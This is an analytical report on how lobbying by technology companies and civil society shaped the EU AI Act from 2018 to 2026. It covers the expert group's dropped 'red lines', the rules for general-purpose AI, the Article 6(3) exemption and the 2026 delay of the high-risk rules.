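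Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into the transparency and inclusiveness of the standard-setting process. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers in the process, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that Commission representatives were noting significant delays in the standards by December 2025.

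### What civil society won

Civil-society groups gained most between the 2021 proposal and the final text. The proposal banned four practices, including social scoring by public authorities. Article 5 of the final Act extends that ban to companies and also bans other practices, such as emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for narrow medical and safety uses. The Commission's guidelines apply the workplace ban to recruitment, so a hiring tool that infers candidates' emotions from video interviews is illegal.

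The bans are a partial success when measured against Chander's list. The ban on citizen scoring is the clearest win. Police may still use live facial recognition in public for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions about individuals that rely solely on profiling or personality traits, so it leaves out software that predicts where crime will happen. AI used at borders or to decide access to public benefits is legal but generally classed as high-risk, and the Act does not apply to military systems.

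The proposal contained no fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 now requires one from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* says the duty will bind most deployers of high-risk systems, but Oxford Law Blogs describes those bound as a narrow class, and the article's wording supports that reading. *Bias baked in* wrongly assigns the assessment to providers. A city council that buys the ranking software has to assess its effect on rights, while a supermarket chain using the same product does not. EDRi had wanted a poor result to stop the deployment automatically, but the article does not require this.

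Articles 85 and 86 gave individuals a role that the 2021 proposal had left out. Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, so a group like EDRi can complain in its own name. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no guarantee of a remedy under the Act. Chander had wanted enforcement to stay with human rights bodies such as equality and data-protection authorities. These bodies can demand documents under the Act, but market surveillance authorities lead its enforcement.

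The employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. A rejected applicant can then ask for a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant may still have a discrimination claim under older equality law, and the explanation could help support it. Liability law helps the applicant less. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software but compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data rather than a lost job. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

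Liberties concluded in April 2024 that the Act favoured industry and law enforcement. The police exceptions in Article 5 support the point about law enforcement. Article 6(3) supports the point about industry, because it lets providers decide that their systems are not high-risk, and the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems. If a provider of hiring software wrongly decides that its product is exempt, the employer may not know that it owes applicants a notice or an explanation, and applicants may not know that they have grounds to complain.

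## What the lobbying records show, 2018 to 2026

Journalists and campaigners have published far more about lobbying after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 than about lobbying in the years when it chose the risk-based design. The fullest accounts of the earlier period are about the High-Level Expert Group.

### The expert group and its red lines

Business held about half of the seats in the EU's AI ethics group. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counts 26 business representatives among 56 members, alongside 21 academics, six civil-society organisations and three public agencies. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, also counts 26 from industry, but out of 52 members. The members included Google, IBM, Airbus, BMW and DIGITALEUROPE, a group that represents most of the large technology companies. According to EUobserver, internal documents show that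 the EU first planned to include more civil-society experts and fewer companies.

Among the other members, at least nine academics and civil-society representatives belonged to institutions with funding from technology companies. Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe, and later led the CEPS study that analysed the consultation's position papers for the Commission. Renda said Google had never interfered in his work. Funding did not always predict what a member would argue. Access Now also received money from technology companies, but it criticised industry's dominance of the group and pushed for bans.

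The group asked the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report that the list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. The April 2019 guidelines used the term "critical concerns" instead.

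Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure that the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Both witnesses had opposed the change, but they were present, and Metzinger complained early. His slides for an event at the European Parliament in March 2019 called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" (Metzinger, 2019). In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described them as a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text in the world on the subject.

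Companies did not win every argument in the group. When Google's representative proposed copying a passage from the company's ethics guidelines, other members refused. Academics also used threats. Klöver and Fanta report that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw over a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people. The group cut the section to a footnote.

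The red lines episode is good evidence that companies shaped an official text. But the guidelines were voluntary, and the dispute was over bans rather than risk tiers. The Commission's 2021 proposal also restored some of the dropped bans. It prohibited social scoring by public authorities and restricted live facial recognition by police, both subjects on Metzinger's list.

It is also unclear how closely the Commission followed the group. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, ethics experts from the group described members' disappointment when the White Paper appeared. Some asked why they had worked for a year and a half if the Commission was going to mostly ignore their detailed proposals. The group's influence is easier to see in the requirements for high-risk systems, which the Commission traced to the guidelines, than in the decision to have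 a high-risk tier.

### Contacts with the Commission before April 2021

Corporate Europe Observatory's allegation of early lobbying for self-assessment rests on earlier research. Schyns summarises that research in one sentence because her own investigation starts with the published proposal. She reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta told the Commission in private meetings that their ethical principles showed they could carry out "robust self-assessment" of high-risk systems. She does not date the meetings, so they may have come too late to affect the draft. The requests for self-assessment that definitely preceded the draft are the public ones that AmCham EU and others made in the 2020 consultation.

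The expert group also produced a self-assessment checklist to help developers test their own systems against the ethics guidelines. The European Commission lists the final version among the group's last results in July 2020. But the checklist was voluntary, and it does not show that the group wanted companies to carry out the legally required checks themselves.

Companies had the means to lobby on a large scale. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) found 612 companies and associations lobbying on EU digital policy, which together spent over €97 million a year, including €5.75 million by Google. It also counted more than 270 meetings, three quarters of them with industry, but the meetings were about the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms.

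There is therefore little published evidence on whether lobbying influenced the choice of a risk-based design. Schyns documents no official who favoured a rights-based law and changed position after meeting a company. That may only be because campaigners concentrated on the later negotiations, and it does not show that companies stayed out of the earlier ones.

### "Risk-based" as an argument about general-purpose AI

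The Commission's 2021 draft left out general-purpose AI. Council minutes that Schyns obtained show the Commission at first saw no need to define it, "as only high-risk use is regulated". The gap was thus in the design before companies began to defend it. In 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed requirements for such systems that were lighter than the high-risk rules and relied on self-assessment.

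Companies argued against this proposal using the draft's logic that risk comes from use. A model has no risk level until someone gives it a use, they said, so the duties should fall on whoever does that. Under this approach, a firm that turned a language model into hiring software would have to comply, but the model's developer would not. Google wrote in a paper sent to the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the rules "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech presidency of the Council that autumn that the Act needed no specific section on general-purpose AI.

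The argument was partly sound, because a developer cannot test a model for every way customers might use it. But some faults, such as bias learned from the training data, begin with the developer, and a small company building a hiring tool may be unable to find or fix them.

In September 2022, BSA, a software lobby group founded by Microsoft, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because leaving general-purpose models out of the Act would have shifted the compliance burden onto small companies. BSA replied that the proposals would hurt developers and users of every size.

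The Council's position of December 2022 left the Commission to decide later which rules would apply. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In March 2023 the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work proposed classifying as high-risk the AI systems that write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. That month, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory.

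The Parliament then dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk, a change OpenAI had asked for, and proposed separate duties for foundation models. International Business Times, citing documents that TIME had obtained, reported that some of OpenAI's proposed amendments were included in the text. This sequence is consistent with what the companies said they wanted, although MEPs like Voss had their own objections.

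National governments took up the argument in the autumn. Bareis (2023) describes how Germany, France and Italy blocked tighter rules for foundation models in November. France and Germany hoped to build their own AI industries around start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. German economy minister Robert Habeck stressed the Act's risk-based approach after meeting industry representatives, prompting the remark in Social Europe about a talking point.

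The final Act regulates general-purpose AI models anyway. Article 53 requires developers to document their models, give information to companies that build on them and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained position papers that show what two companies wanted in 2023.

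| Request in 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Reject the tier for advanced models (Google) | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| Remove copyright disclosure (Google and Microsoft) | A public summary of the content used for training |
| Limit transparency duties to deepfakes (Google) or to images, audio and video (Microsoft) | Chatbots must also make clear that they are machines |
| Remove references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Developers must evaluate the most capable models, but the Act does not require an outside assessor |
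| Focus on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact (Microsoft) | Developers must document energy consumption |

The companies failed to keep the models out of the law but avoided some of the outside scrutiny. They had another chance to influence the details when experts appointed by the Commission drafted a code of practice for the new duties. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs while civil society and small firms had limited access (Euronews, 2025).

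### What the meeting counts prove

From January to mid-October 2023, MEPs recorded 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. Senior Commission officials recorded 97, 84 of them with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory gives these shares as 66% and 86%. Civil-society groups had about one in ten of the MEPs' meetings.

These numbers are incomplete. Most MEPs did not have to report their meetings, and neither did their assistants. One assistant told Schyns that assistants and advisers do the actual drafting. National diplomats in the Council did not have to declare meetings either. The researchers identified AI meetings by searching for words in their descriptions, so they will have missed any that were described vaguely.

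Even a complete count of meetings would show who had access, but not what they asked for or whether anyone agreed. The Parliament met mostly with business in 2023, yet it wanted wider bans and added the fundamental rights impact assessment. These meetings all took place at least two years after the Commission chose a risk-based design.

Documents that show both a request and a later change are better evidence. Uber, for example, complained to the Commission that the draft treated all AI used in employment as high-risk instead of assessing it case by case. The Parliament then proposed letting providers notify the authorities that their systems posed no significant harm. Microsoft supported this but wanted companies to keep the assessment to themselves unless an authority asked for it.

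More than a hundred civil-society organisations opposed the exception, and the Parliament's own legal service warned that a later version gave producers "wide room" to decide for themselves. Negotiators still agreed to the exception in principle in October 2023, and it became Article 6(3). Because lawmakers moved towards the companies' position despite this opposition and advice, the exception is stronger evidence of industry influence than anything in the record on the tiers. Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, because the adopted text still required providers to register the systems they exempted.

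Access also helped companies react quickly. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft responded to a plan for tiers of foundation models four days before the press reported it. A civil-society group relying on the news would have learned of the plan only after Microsoft had sent its response.

### The campaign to delay the high-risk rules

Companies worked hard against the law, which would be odd if industry had got the design it wanted. In June 2023, 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" in an open letter. They objected mainly to the regulation of foundation models, so the letter is weaker evidence about the high-risk tier than people sometimes assume. In a more relevant letter from July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, including the high-risk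 rules.

The Commission ruled out a pause that same month. In November 2025 it proposed one for the high-risk rules, as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law. The reversal could suggest lobbying, but Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause as well as companies, and the technical standards were late.

Negotiators agreed the amendments on 7 May 2026. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the European Parliament approved them on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and that the Council followed on 29 June. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) dates their publication to 24 July. They took effect three days later, less than a week before the rules for AI used in hiring and for other listed purposes would have started to apply. The amendments delayed those rules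 to December 2027, giving providers another 16 months.

The technology sector's annual lobbying spending also rose, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* summarises an NGO analysis, according to which the Commission's wider package repeated the industry's messages, for example that data protection holds back innovation.

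The fight over these rules shows that many companies disliked the high-risk duties, but the design may still have served them well, because a system built on self-assessment and technical standards is easy to loosen. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The amending law cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay. Industry supplied most of the people writing the standards and also gained time from the delay, but this does not prove that anyone stalled on purpose.

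A right to challenge an automated decision could have taken effect without a standard. But lawmakers can weaken rights-based laws too, and the Commission's November 2025 package also proposed changes to the GDPR.

The amendments delayed the high-risk rules and exempted machinery from direct application of the Act, one of the three exemptions DIGITALEUROPE had asked for in 2025. For medical devices, DIGITALEUROPE got a weaker provision, which EUbusiness says lets the EU limit the Act's application where a sector's rules already contain similar requirements for AI. The Commission says the delay changes when the high-risk rules apply but not their content, which is true of the rules for hiring software.

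Industry did not control the outcome. The amendments ban AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent, and they shorten the time that some providers have to start marking AI-generated content. They also keep fundamental rights impact assessments, which some industry groups had asked lawmakers to drop. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time.

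### Replies from the people involved

Several people have answered parts of the charge against industry. Bonefeld-Dahl called the expert group "very diverse", and a Commission spokesperson defended its range of expertise and views. Floridi, whose Oxford research group took money from Google and Microsoft, told EUobserver that funders had no influence on his advisory work. When Schyns asked Voss about SME Connect, a small-business network whose supporters include large technology companies, he said it only brings people together and takes no position of its own. Google and Meta did not respond to her questions, and Microsoft said it could not accommodate the request.

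These answers cover the group's membership, the experts' funding and the role of lobbying networks, but not whether companies persuaded the Commission to base the law on risk.
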